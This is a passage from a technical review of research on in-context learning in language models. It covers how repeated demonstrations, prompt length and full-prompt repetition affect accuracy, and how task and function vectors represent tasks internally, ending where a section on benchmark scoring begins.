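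In another experiment, Yan and colleagues reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always D. The demonstrations remained valid, but "Answer:" was always followed by "D". The table shows how five such demonstrations affected answers to new questions.

| Correct answer to the new question | Balanced demonstrations | All answers D |
|---|---|---|
| D | 59.5% | 77.2% |
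| A, B or C (average) | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| All questions | 63.2% | 62.8% |

Each letter was the correct answer to the same number of questions, so the last row is a weighted average of the other two. Repeating one answer made the model much more accurate when that answer was correct and less accurate when it wasn't. Overall accuracy hardly changed because these effects nearly cancelled out.

An irrelevant phrase can have a similar effect. Yan and colleagues added a polite phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" only to demonstrations with the answer D, but to every test question. With one demonstration, adding the phrase raised accuracy on questions with the answer D from 59.7% to 63.6% and lowered it on the other questions from 63.7% to 61.2%. As in the lid example, the model linked an answer to words that happened to appear near it.

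Self-reinforcement is a plausible explanation for the CLEVR losses. If the answer to a single example is 3, four copies repeat that answer four times, and the model may become more likely to answer 3 whatever the new picture contains. With two or more shots, the copies usually repeat different numbers, and the losses were no longer consistent. Zong and colleagues don't report the model's wrong answers, which would show whether this explanation is right.

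Repeat has no such imbalance, because each copy contains the same number of examples from each class, but its labels come in a fixed order. In the kettle prompt, repeating the examples without shuffling gives "positive, negative, positive, negative", and a model that continues the series will answer "positive" next. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, could produce this error.

Shuffling the demonstrations breaks up the series, and Xu and colleagues found that Repeat+Shuffle generally did better than Repeat. This is the clearest sign that repetition itself causes some of the harm. The two prompts have the same length and the same number of copies of each demonstration, so neither length nor miscounted evidence can explain the difference. But the comparison applies only to the part of the loss that shuffling removes. Shuffling does not remove links between words and labels,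 such as the one between "lid" and "negative".

### The effect of length

Some of the loss may come from the length of the prompt rather than from repetition. Du and colleagues found that models solved problems less well when blank space separated the necessary information from the question. Blank space contains no misleading words or labels, so this result suggests that length alone can hurt performance.

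The losses that Levy and colleagues found with repeated facts also suggest that length is a cause. Overfitting is unlikely there, because the model had to reason from the facts in the repeated paragraphs rather than generalise from them as examples. Self-reinforcement remains possible, since the same sentences appeared many times.

Prompts made entirely of different examples can also lower accuracy. Zong and colleagues tested five models with up to 64 examples. One of them, LongVA-7B, can take in more than 200,000 tokens. When asked to read the text inside a red box in an image, it was right 26.0% of the time without examples, and 15.3%, 10.8% and 5.5% of the time with 16, 32 and 64 different examples. Repetition can't explain the drop, but adding examples also added images, so the result may not carry over to text-only prompts. Another of the five models, IDEFICS-9B, improved on the same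 task, from 28.0% with eight examples to 33.5% with 64.

Length can't explain every loss after copying. The best counterexample is the CLEVR task, where Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell by about 10 points with four copies of one example. The model uses 256 tokens for each image, so the copies and the test image take up about 1,280 tokens, plus a little text, and its training had covered inputs of 2,048. Length is enough to explain the drop on operator induction from 25.0% to 18.3% with eight shots and four copies of each. The 32 example images alone fill all 8,192 tokens that the model could accept in the test, so the full prompt exceeded the limit.

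FILM-7B's results also suggest that length is not the only problem. The model scored 78.3% in the Replay control, which has 16 tasks and a second copy of the relevant demonstrations, but 76.5% in Repeat. The Replay prompt is slightly longer and contains 15 irrelevant tasks, so if length were the only problem, the score in Replay should have been no higher. Mistral-7B showed the reverse, with 76.4% in Replay and 77.3% in Repeat. The differences are small, and the causes may well matter to different degrees in the two models.

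Length and repetition need different remedies. Du and colleagues propose that the model recite the relevant evidence before it solves the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. In a Repeat prompt, the model would write out each demonstration once and then classify the review. If accuracy returned to the level of Single-task ICL, the model must have understood the demonstrations well enough but failed to apply them over the full length of the prompt. Task Haystack does not allow this recitation, because it takes the model's answer from the first token after the prompt.

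Deleting duplicate examples is an easier remedy that works against all of these causes. Both models in Task Haystack did better with one copy than with roughly 16. They also improved with the first few copies, though, so deleting every duplicate may reduce accuracy slightly.

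## Why does repeating the whole prompt often help?

Mistral-7B and FILM-7B did worse with about 16 copies of the demonstrations than with one. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) instead gave models two consecutive copies of the whole prompt as a single input. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy often rose and never fell significantly.

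### 47 wins in 70 tests

The researchers tested seven models in February and March 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro) and two were mathematical (GSM8K, with school word problems, and MATH, with harder ones). They designed the other two themselves. NameIndex asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, and MiddleMatch asks which entry in a list stands between two others. Each multiple-choice benchmark was run in two versions, one with the question first and one with the answer options first, which makes ten tests per model and 70 in total.

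To decide whether a difference was significant, they used McNemar's test, which ignores all questions that both prompts get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the doubled prompt, and c the number it gets right only with the single one. In its usual form, the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a difference is significant at the 10% level if the result exceeds 2.71. If b is 30 and c is 15, the result is 5, and the doubled prompt wins. If c is 20, the result is only 2, which counts as a tie.

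The doubled prompt won 47 of the 70 tests, tied 23 and lost none. If the second copy had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, split between wins and losses.

However, some of the tests favoured repetition. Leviathan and colleagues designed NameIndex and MiddleMatch to show its usefulness, and the gains on them were large, with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rising from 21.3% to 97.3% on NameIndex. Gains were also larger when the options came before the question, which makes the task harder for a reason explained below. Together, the two designed tasks and the options-first tests account for 35 of the 70 tests. Even if the doubled prompt won all 35, it also won at least 12 of the other 35 and lost none.

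### What the second copy can draw on

The proposed explanation is causal attention, under which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Take a prompt of two sentences.

```
The queue is Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Ellen. Who is third?
```

If we call the first sentence A and the second B, the doubled prompt is A B A′ B′.

1. In A, the token "Carla" can draw on "The queue is Ana, Ben" but not on the question. Nothing yet indicates whether the user will ask for the third name, the last or the longest.
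2. In B, the question can draw on the list. The model's representations of the names stay as they were, though, so it has to find the third name among representations that it formed without knowing the question.
3. In A′, the second "Carla" can draw on the whole first copy, including "Who is third?". Its representation can now include both its position in the queue and the fact that the question asks about that position.
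4. In B′, the question can draw on these new representations, as can the answer that follows.

Repeating the prompt lets the model process the earlier parts again with the later parts in context, even though the second copy adds no new facts. This explains why the order of question and options matters. If the question comes first, the model can already use it when processing the options, so a second copy helps less.

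Leviathan and colleagues also added periods after the prompt until it was as long as the doubled one, and told the model to ignore them. They found no improvement, which rules out a benefit from length alone. The test is less informative about whether extra computation helps, because the model was told to ignore the added tokens.

Experiments with images test the explanation more directly. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a question about it, then repeated both in the same order. They compared this with a prompt that put both copies of the image before both copies of the question. The two prompts have the same content and length, but in the second, the model processes both copies of the image before it reads the question. Averaged over six benchmarks, all three models compared scored higher with the alternating order, by 0.3, 0.5 and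 1.2 points. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 68.9% with one copy of the prompt, 69.8% with the alternating order and 68.6% with the images first, so repetition helped this model only in the alternating order.

A second test blocked the repeated image from using information from the first image and question. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on 447 logic questions fell from 59.3% to 55.9%, slightly below the 56.8% it scored with the image shown once and the question twice. That drop is only 15 answers, and blocking attention can itself disrupt a model that was not trained with such blocking.

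Extra tokens can also help when they carry no information. Zhang and colleagues found that placing a blank white image between two copies of the question raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's score on seven reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points, compared with the two copies alone. The blank image did better than a copy of the real one. They suggest that the model uses the added positions as a scratchpad for information about the question. The benefit depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained only 0.1 points.

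### Demonstrations that can draw on one another

The same reasoning applies to few-shot prompts. With four demonstrations in the order d₁ d₂ d₃ d₄, the model processes the first without any other examples, the second with one, and so on. Only the test input can draw on all four. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, tried to remedy this with a method called Repeated Demonstration, which puts copies of the later examples at the front:

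d₂′ d₃′ d₄′ d₁ d₂ d₃ d₄ q

Here q is the test input and the marks indicate copies. Repetition lets d₁ draw on all the other examples, but it also lets d₃ draw on its own earlier copy, which includes the correct answer. Gong and colleagues argue that the model then copies that answer instead of using the relation between inputs and answers.

They therefore restricted attention with a sliding window, so that no demonstration could draw on its own copy:

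- d₁ can draw on d₂′, d₃′ and d₄′.
- d₂ can draw on d₃′, d₄′ and d₁.
- d₃ can draw on d₄′, d₁ and d₂.
- d₄ can draw on d₁, d₂ and d₃.
- q can draw on d₁ to d₄.

The opening marker of the text stays available throughout. Without it, LLaMA-65B did worse than random guessing.

The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks. The labels did not describe the categories they stood for, so a model had to learn what they meant from the examples. Random guessing would score 43.1%. The values for the two smaller models are averages of the paper's results for each task.

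| Model | Examples once | Examples repeated | Repeated, with sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 48.1% | 47.8% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | 52.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.8% | 60.2% | 65.0% |

Repetition alone made little difference. With LLaMA-65B, it raised accuracy on two of the six tasks and lowered it slightly on the other four. Adding the sliding window clearly improved the two larger models. However, over half of LLaMA-65B's gain came from one task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

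Gong and colleagues also varied how many demonstrations the window covered, this time choosing demonstrations similar to the test input. LLaMA-65B scored 60.8% when each demonstration could draw only on itself, and 71.3%, 74.0% and 74.3% when each could also draw on one, two or three others. The test input had access to all four demonstrations each time, so the model evidently benefits when the demonstrations can draw on one another.

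The shortcut they describe may explain why repeating demonstrations helped much less than repeating questions. The sample prompts that Leviathan and colleagues print contain no worked examples, so the first copy of each prompt has a question and perhaps some options, but no answer for the model to reproduce.

### Reasoning before the answer

The benefit almost disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. In 28 tests, the doubled prompt did better in five, worse in one and tied in 22. The researchers had expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt. A restatement comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, much like a second copy.

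Reasoning models copy a lot from their prompts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured what share of the three-word sequences in a model's reasoning also occurred in the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some overlap is unavoidable because any solution has to reuse some names and numbers. However, with prompts of 64,000 tokens, more than half of the ten-word sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also occurred in the prompt, which is hard to explain without copying.

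Zhang and colleagues compared the two conditions in a text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B. One set of prompts required an immediate answer, while the benchmarks' default prompts made reasoning optional. The table gives accuracy with one copy of the question and with two.

| Benchmark | Immediate answer | Default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 93.8% → 95.4% | 95.8% → 96.6% |
| GSM8K | 39.8% → 47.3% | 95.6% → 95.7% |
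| MATH-500 | 40.0% → 44.4% | 80.2% → 81.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.5% → 22.2% | 48.4% → 49.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% → 57.9% | 68.8% → 69.1% |
| Average gain | 3.09 points | 0.67 points |

The average gain fell by more than three quarters, but this somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning. On GSM8K, the model already scored 95.6% with the default prompt, so a second copy could add little. With GSM8K excluded, the average gain fell from about 2.0 points to 0.8. On MATH-500, the second copy eliminated about 7% of the errors in both conditions.

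Repeating the question can still help models with more room to improve when they write out their work. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), doing so raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.6% to 79.4% when the model solved the problems by writing programs, but by only 0.7 points when it first made a plan in words.

Turning off a model's reasoning setting doesn't always stop it from reasoning in its answer. Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, asked models 25 school test questions in 43 languages, five times each. Doubling the prompt raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.2% for GPT-5.1 without reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 87.5% to 86.6%. This may be because GPT-5.1 wrote only about 11 tokens per answer, enough for little more than the answer itself, while Claude Haiku wrote more than 500 and was probably working through the problem anyway.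 For GPT-5.1, even a low level of reasoning helped more than the second copy, raising accuracy to 93.7%, but it took about ten times as much output.

With images, the gain didn't shrink. Repeating both the image and the question raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average by 1.3 points when it answered immediately and by 1.4 with default prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that written reasoning can restate a question but can't produce a new representation of the image. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, gained at least 2.2 points at every level of reasoning they tested. Reasoning therefore seems to replace the second copy only for material the model can restate in words.

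### Where a second copy lowers accuracy

Repeating the prompt can also lower accuracy when there is no reasoning step to explain the drop. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares full-prompt repetition on three small models with its own method, which repeats only selected tokens. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | One copy | Two full copies | Selected tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
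| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 74.0% | 72.9% | 75.8% |

These results come from single runs, but MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so Qwen's loss of 2.2 points means about 300 more wrong answers. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

PARTREP selects the tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text. Each token's score is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives it. A token with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6. A small added network estimates which tokens have the highest scores, so the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt an extra time. PARTREP then adds those tokens after the prompt, under a line telling the model to pay attention to them. For a question about farmers who hunt the hawks that eat their chickens, the added tokens include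 "chickens", "hunted" and "mice".

Selective repetition, which repeats only some of the prompt's tokens, was originally meant to save computation. Doubling a prompt of 100 tokens raises the number of token pairs that attention has to compare from 5,050 to 20,100. Selective repetition needed less computation than repeating the whole prompt and helped on MMLU, but it was not better overall. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with one copy of the prompt, 68.5% with two full copies and 68.3% when only selected tokens were repeated. Two full copies did best on five of the seven benchmarks.

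Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the full copy may make the prompt too long. This seems doubtful for Qwen2.5-3B, because its prompts in these seven benchmarks averaged about 236 tokens, or 471 after doubling. Full repetition also raised the same model's score on RULER, which uses much longer prompts, from 77.7% to 79.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000. The reason MMLU is different remains unclear.

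### Differences from Task Haystack

The number of copies is the most obvious difference from the Repeat control in Task Haystack, and researchers have tested it directly. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that accuracy peaked at two or three readings of a question, while Xu and colleagues saw a decline after eight copies of the demonstrations. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies generally did about as well as two, and often much better on their two list tasks. The best number evidently depends on the material. Accuracy may decline earlier with repeated questions partly because a model that has seen a question many times may write it out again instead of answering, a cause that Task Haystack excludes.

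There is less direct evidence on prompt length. On RULER, the gain for Qwen2.5-3B disappeared at 16,000 tokens, where it scored 72.3% with either one copy or two. Gong and colleagues used two copies throughout but increased the number of different demonstrations. With plain repetition, LLaMA-65B's accuracy on film reviews fell by 12.0 points between 24 and 30 demonstrations and by another 25.2 points between 30 and 40. Two copies can therefore be too many when the prompt is long. However, LLaMA's window is only 2,048 tokens, and a doubled set of 40 demonstrations may not have fitted. Separating the effects of copy count and prompt length would require varying them independently.

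Model size affects the gains within some families, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. With the sliding window, larger LLaMA models gained more, partly because the small ones had barely learned the tasks. With images, Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.8 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.1 at 7 billion, 1.4 at 32 billion and 1.3 at 72 billion. Mistral-7B and FILM-7B are small, and small models tend to gain less, but both improved with the first few copies.

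Reasoning can't explain the conflict either. The models in Task Haystack had no chance to reason, so they should have been among those that benefit most from repetition.

A more likely reason is that Repeat copies the instruction and the demonstrations but not the test input, which appears only once, at the end. The model can therefore read the kettle reviews in light of one another, but not in light of the new review it has to classify. Repeating the whole prompt would put that review into the first copy, so the model could use it when reading the second set of demonstrations. Other results suggest that it matters which part of the prompt is repeated. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), a second copy of the instruction improved how well the output met automatic checks, but accuracy stayed at 60.21%. Leviathan and colleagues also cite an experiment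 in which repeating only the question brought no gain. The explanation is still an inference for Task Haystack, because none of these studies compares partial and full repetition on its tasks. Two copies of the kettle prompt, with the new review in both, would be enough for a first test.

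## How do models represent a task internally?

Accuracy scores can't show whether a model represents an instruction and its paraphrase as the same task. A model can get the same score on two prompts by different means, and it can represent the task correctly but make a mistake at a later step. Researchers have therefore looked for a pattern of activations that represents the task. If each task has a single such pattern, then an instruction, its paraphrase and a set of demonstrations should all produce it.

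### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) studies prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". The researchers suspected that the earlier layers condense the examples into a summary of the rule, stored at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this summary to "Corn".

To test this, they gave a model the same demonstrations followed by another word, "Plum". They copied its activations at the last arrow from an intermediate layer and called this list of numbers the task vector. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced its activations at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector. The model now had no demonstrations in its prompt, and the vector contained no information about corn.

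Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, using seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20% when they had neither demonstrations nor the vector. In LLaMA-7B, different demonstrations of the same task also produced vectors that were closer to one another than to those from other tasks.

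The vector can outweigh the demonstrations. When the demonstrations mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet (a → b), the model was right 92% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues kept those demonstrations but inserted the vector for capital letters (a → A), the model gave the correct capital instead 77% of the time. If the same is true of longer prompts, a model that forms the wrong task state could answer wrongly even when the demonstrations are correct. However, these tasks all have one-token answers and are simpler than most in Task Haystack.

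### Function vectors, with antonyms as an example

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the same kind of information to particular attention heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. One of their tasks is to give the opposite of a word. A short prompt for it might look like this:

```
tall → short
early → late
noisy → quiet
rough →
```

The answer is "smooth". The researchers build a function vector for antonyms as follows.

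1. They give the model many correct antonym prompts, record the output of every attention head at the final token, and average the outputs for each head.
2. They shuffle the answers, so that "tall" goes with "late" and "early" with "quiet". The examples no longer show the rule, and "smooth" becomes less likely.
3. They replace one head's output in the shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts, then measure how much more likely "smooth" becomes. If its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's effect is 0.07.
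4. They repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected 10 of its 448 heads.
5. They add up the averages of those ten heads from the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms. The same ten heads yield a different vector for each task.

In symbols, the effect of head a on a shuffled prompt p̃ and the function vector for task t are

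effect(a) = P(correct answer | p̃, a replaced by āₜ) − P(correct answer | p̃)

vₜ = sum of āₜ over the selected heads

where āₜ is the head's average output on correct prompts for the task. To use the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activations at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers. The prompt can then be as short as "rough →".

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French. It counts only test words that the model gets right with ten normal examples.

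| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector works better with shuffled examples, probably because they still show the format of the answers.

A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. In one test, the antonym vector produced the right opposite for 48.2% of words. Todd and colleagues built another vector that favoured the same 100 words to the same degree, but it succeeded for only 4.8%. The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the opposite without the vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it.

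This portability shows that a task state can work in very different contexts. Every vector here came from demonstrations in one format, so the results don't show whether differently worded prompts form the same state.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both kinds of vector tend to work only when they are taken from the colons just before an answer, such as the one in "Answer:" in the kettle prompt. In a long prompt, the model therefore has to gather information about the task at the last colon from demonstrations that may be thousands of tokens back.

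*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues' measurements on letter and list tasks fit this idea. As they added new demonstrations, the vectors for a task moved towards a common end point, and their variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/K for K demonstrations. Accuracy hardly fell even when up to 40% of the demonstrations were wrong, as one would expect if the errors partly average out. However, their prompts were short and contained only one task, so the results don't show how well a vector forms when the prompt also contains demonstrations of 15 other tasks.

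### Instructions compared with demonstrations

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with demonstrations, such as the pairs Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago. Given Egypt, a model should answer Cairo in either case. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the same internal representation of the task in both cases.

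The researchers extended the function-vector method to instructions. They showed Llama-3.1-405B examples from each of about 50 tasks and had it write many instructions, some short and some long. The short ones for the antonym task include "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each task and model, they kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts, 20 per instruction.

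The next step needs a prompt that gives no information about the task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with other text of similar length and probability. They used tokens sampled from the model, snippets of Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. They then restored one head's average output at a time, as with the shuffled antonyms, and built each vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects.

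Adding these vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions helped much more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 7.7% without an instruction and 85.1% with one of the five best instructions. The vectors were more effective in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

The researchers measured the overlap between the 20 heads selected using instructions and the 20 selected using demonstrations. The last column of the table shows how many heads two random sets of 20 would share on average.

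| Model (base and instruct versions) | Attention heads | Heads in both sets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 7 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4 of 20 | 0.4 |

The overlap is about ten times what chance would produce, but most of the heads differ. The cut-off at 20 may exaggerate the difference, since a head that ranks 20th with demonstrations and 21st with instructions counts as not shared.

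In another test, the researchers built vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other kind. These mixed vectors always worked less well than the ordinary ones. They usually lost less accuracy when the heads were selected with instructions and the outputs came from demonstrations than the other way round. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models follow instructions partly by using heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

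Their effect scores support this asymmetry less clearly. In absolute terms, the instruction heads had a larger effect in demonstration prompts than the demonstration heads had in instruction prompts. The researchers point out that the median effect over all heads is smaller in demonstration prompts, so the difference isn't simply due to larger effects there. The strongest heads, however, do have larger effects in demonstration prompts. In relative terms, the instruction heads had only 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' effect in demonstration prompts, while the demonstration heads had 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' effect in instruction prompts.

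Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. This could mean that each vector contains information that the other lacks. In some cases, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain comes from steering the model more strongly towards the task.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations activate partly overlapping mechanisms and don't produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors can detect. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion. They acknowledge that they can't prove a common representation doesn't exist, and they tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some of the difference between demonstration heads and instruction heads may also come from the selection method, which picks demonstration heads that restore the correct answer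 when the examples are wrong and instruction heads that restore it when the instruction is replaced with irrelevant text.

If the information from instructions and demonstrations is partly separate, good demonstrations should help compensate for a poor instruction, as they did in Gu and colleagues' experiments with T5.

### Paraphrases of the same instruction

Davidson and colleagues averaged over five wordings for each task, so they did not compare individual paraphrases. Their closest comparison was between short and long instructions. In the heads that instructions and demonstrations share, the average activations for short and long instructions were more similar to each other than to those for demonstrations. Two wordings of an instruction therefore seem to produce more similar states than an instruction and a set of examples do, although averaging may hide differences between individual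 wordings.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for paraphrased sentences, though these were not task instructions. The activations for two paraphrases differed in the early layers but became similar in the middle ones. To check that this similarity reflected meaning, the researchers averaged the activations for translations of a sentence and removed that component. The similarity between paraphrases then dropped sharply, mostly in the middle layers. A model may therefore discard much of the difference in wording by those layers, where task vectors also tend to work best.

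Similar activations don't guarantee the same answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five wordings of a counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B. The correct count was 10. Just before layer 26, the researchers read off the number that the model's activations indicated most strongly. For two of the wordings, that number was 10, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. For a third wording, the number was 8, but the model correctly answered 10.

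These readings reflect a provisional answer rather than the task, and two states can favour the same number while differing in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to judge paraphrases only by how similar a model's activations look. A better test is to insert the activations from one wording into a prompt that uses another wording and see whether the answers change.

### Do models look for similar examples?

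Task vectors suggest that a model summarises its demonstrations as a rule. It could also find the examples most like the new input and reuse their answers. Given a new review about a broken lid, it would then find the earlier review about a lid and reuse its answer, "negative".

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, argue that this kind of lookup explains most of the benefit of very long prompts. They used five classification datasets with 6 to 151 possible answers. For a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context window, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

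More demonstrations could help because each one can attend to more of the others, or because the test input can attend to more of them. To separate these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each block could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the test input could attend to everything. On Banking-77, a set of customer questions with 77 categories, blocks of 50 demonstrations preserved 95% of the accuracy achieved with unrestricted attention. Blocks of fewer than ten reduced accuracy almost to zero, so accuracy does depend on demonstrations attending to some others nearby. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that their model improved when each demonstration could attend to one to three others.

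The experiment shows that long-range links between demonstrations matter little. The researchers only inferred that the model relies more on similar examples, because they didn't measure how much attention each example received. A model that formed a task vector as a weighted sum of all the demonstrations could produce the same result.

Their retrieval experiments are better evidence that the model relies on similar examples. A search program selected the demonstrations that shared the most words with each test input. With one demonstration, this raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points over random selection, but with 1,500 it added only 4.9 points. A random set of 1,500 already contains many similar examples, and the model seems able to find them without retrieval.

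Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested the idea on more kinds of task. They removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test input or the 10% least similar, and calculated

ratio = score without the least similar / score without the most similar

averaged over prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 70% without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.14. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples are no more useful than others.

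Classification tasks had high ratios, while most mathematics, reasoning and summarization tasks had ratios close to 1. The ratios for classification remained higher when Zou and colleagues replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same answers, so missing categories did not cause the loss. They conclude that the other tasks require a model to learn from all the examples. But the ratio would also be near 1 if the model hardly used its examples, and they found that some reasoning tasks gained little from extra examples.

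Models therefore seem to rely on similar examples, as Bertsch and colleagues proposed, mainly in classification. This is relevant to Task Haystack, which consists entirely of classification tasks, although most of the datasets in these studies have far more categories. If a model finds the kettle demonstrations because they are reviews like the test input, paraphrasing the instruction should do little harm. The same reliance could mislead the model when another task in the prompt has similar inputs but different answers, such as sorting reviews by type of product.

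### Two ways a paraphrase could fail

When a model does worse with a paraphrased instruction at the end of a long prompt, it may have formed the wrong task state, for example by reading "say if the opinion is positive" as a request to judge the product. Better wording would fix that. Or the model may have formed the right state but failed to use it to find the kettle demonstrations among those for other tasks. In that case, it would help more to put the relevant demonstrations at the end or retrieve them separately.

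The Task Haystack results don't distinguish between these failures. Mistral-7B had difficulty using the relevant demonstrations in the long prompt even without rewording, but either failure could have caused the small further drop in performance from the paraphrase.

An experiment could separate the effects of the task state and the search for examples by correcting them one at a time. The tester would first build a function vector for the original instruction, v(d), and one for the paraphrase, v(d′), using the same attention heads and short prompts with no demonstrations. The tester would then add each vector to a prompt with neither an instruction nor examples. If v(d′) leads to worse answers than v(d), the paraphrase probably produces a different or weaker task state.

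Accuracy alone may be too coarse for this comparison. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model is about as accurate with it as with demonstrations, and more accurate than with no examples. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a good vector should also reproduce the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Those probabilities could reveal a small difference between two wordings even when both lead to the same label.

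The tester would then make two changes, separately, to the long prompt that ends with the paraphrase. The first adds v(d) − v(d′) at the final token, which replaces the paraphrase's contribution with the original's. Using the difference, rather than v(d) alone, avoids the stronger effect that Davidson and colleagues saw when they added a vector twice. The second blocks the final instruction and test input from drawing on the other 15 tasks, so that the model can use only the right demonstrations. The table shows what should happen to the accuracy gap between the original and the paraphrase. In the last row, both wordings have the same blocking.

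| Change | Different task state | Right state, but the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add v(d) − v(d′) | The gap closes | The gap remains |
| Block the other tasks | The gap may close, because the right examples can correct the state | The gap closes |

Changing the vector is therefore the more informative of the two changes. If neither change closes the gap, the cause may be something else in the wording, such as the order of the labels.

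A function vector can make a model do a task with no examples, so adding one might raise accuracy without helping the model find the demonstrations. To check, the tester can repeat the experiment with the relevant demonstrations removed. If the vector still helps as much, the paraphrase was just a weaker instruction. If it helps only when the demonstrations are present, the task state appears to guide the search for them.

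The method may need some adjustment for Task Haystack. Davidson and colleagues left out tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news because their generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. Instructions that name the labels, as the kettle prompt does, should avoid this problem. An average loss of about 1 point is also too small to study this way, so the tester should focus on paraphrases that cause large losses. Choosing these paraphrases on one half of the test inputs and running the experiment on the other half would guard against selecting losses due to chance.

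## How much of the fragility comes from the scoring and the benchmarks?

Some of the reported fragility may come from the tests rather than the models. Experiments on rewording compare scores, and a score can change even when the model's underlying answer doesn't. For example, a new wording may lead the model to give the right answer in a form that the scoring method doesn't accept. Scores can also mislead when a model was trained on the test questions.

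### How rank classification reads an answer

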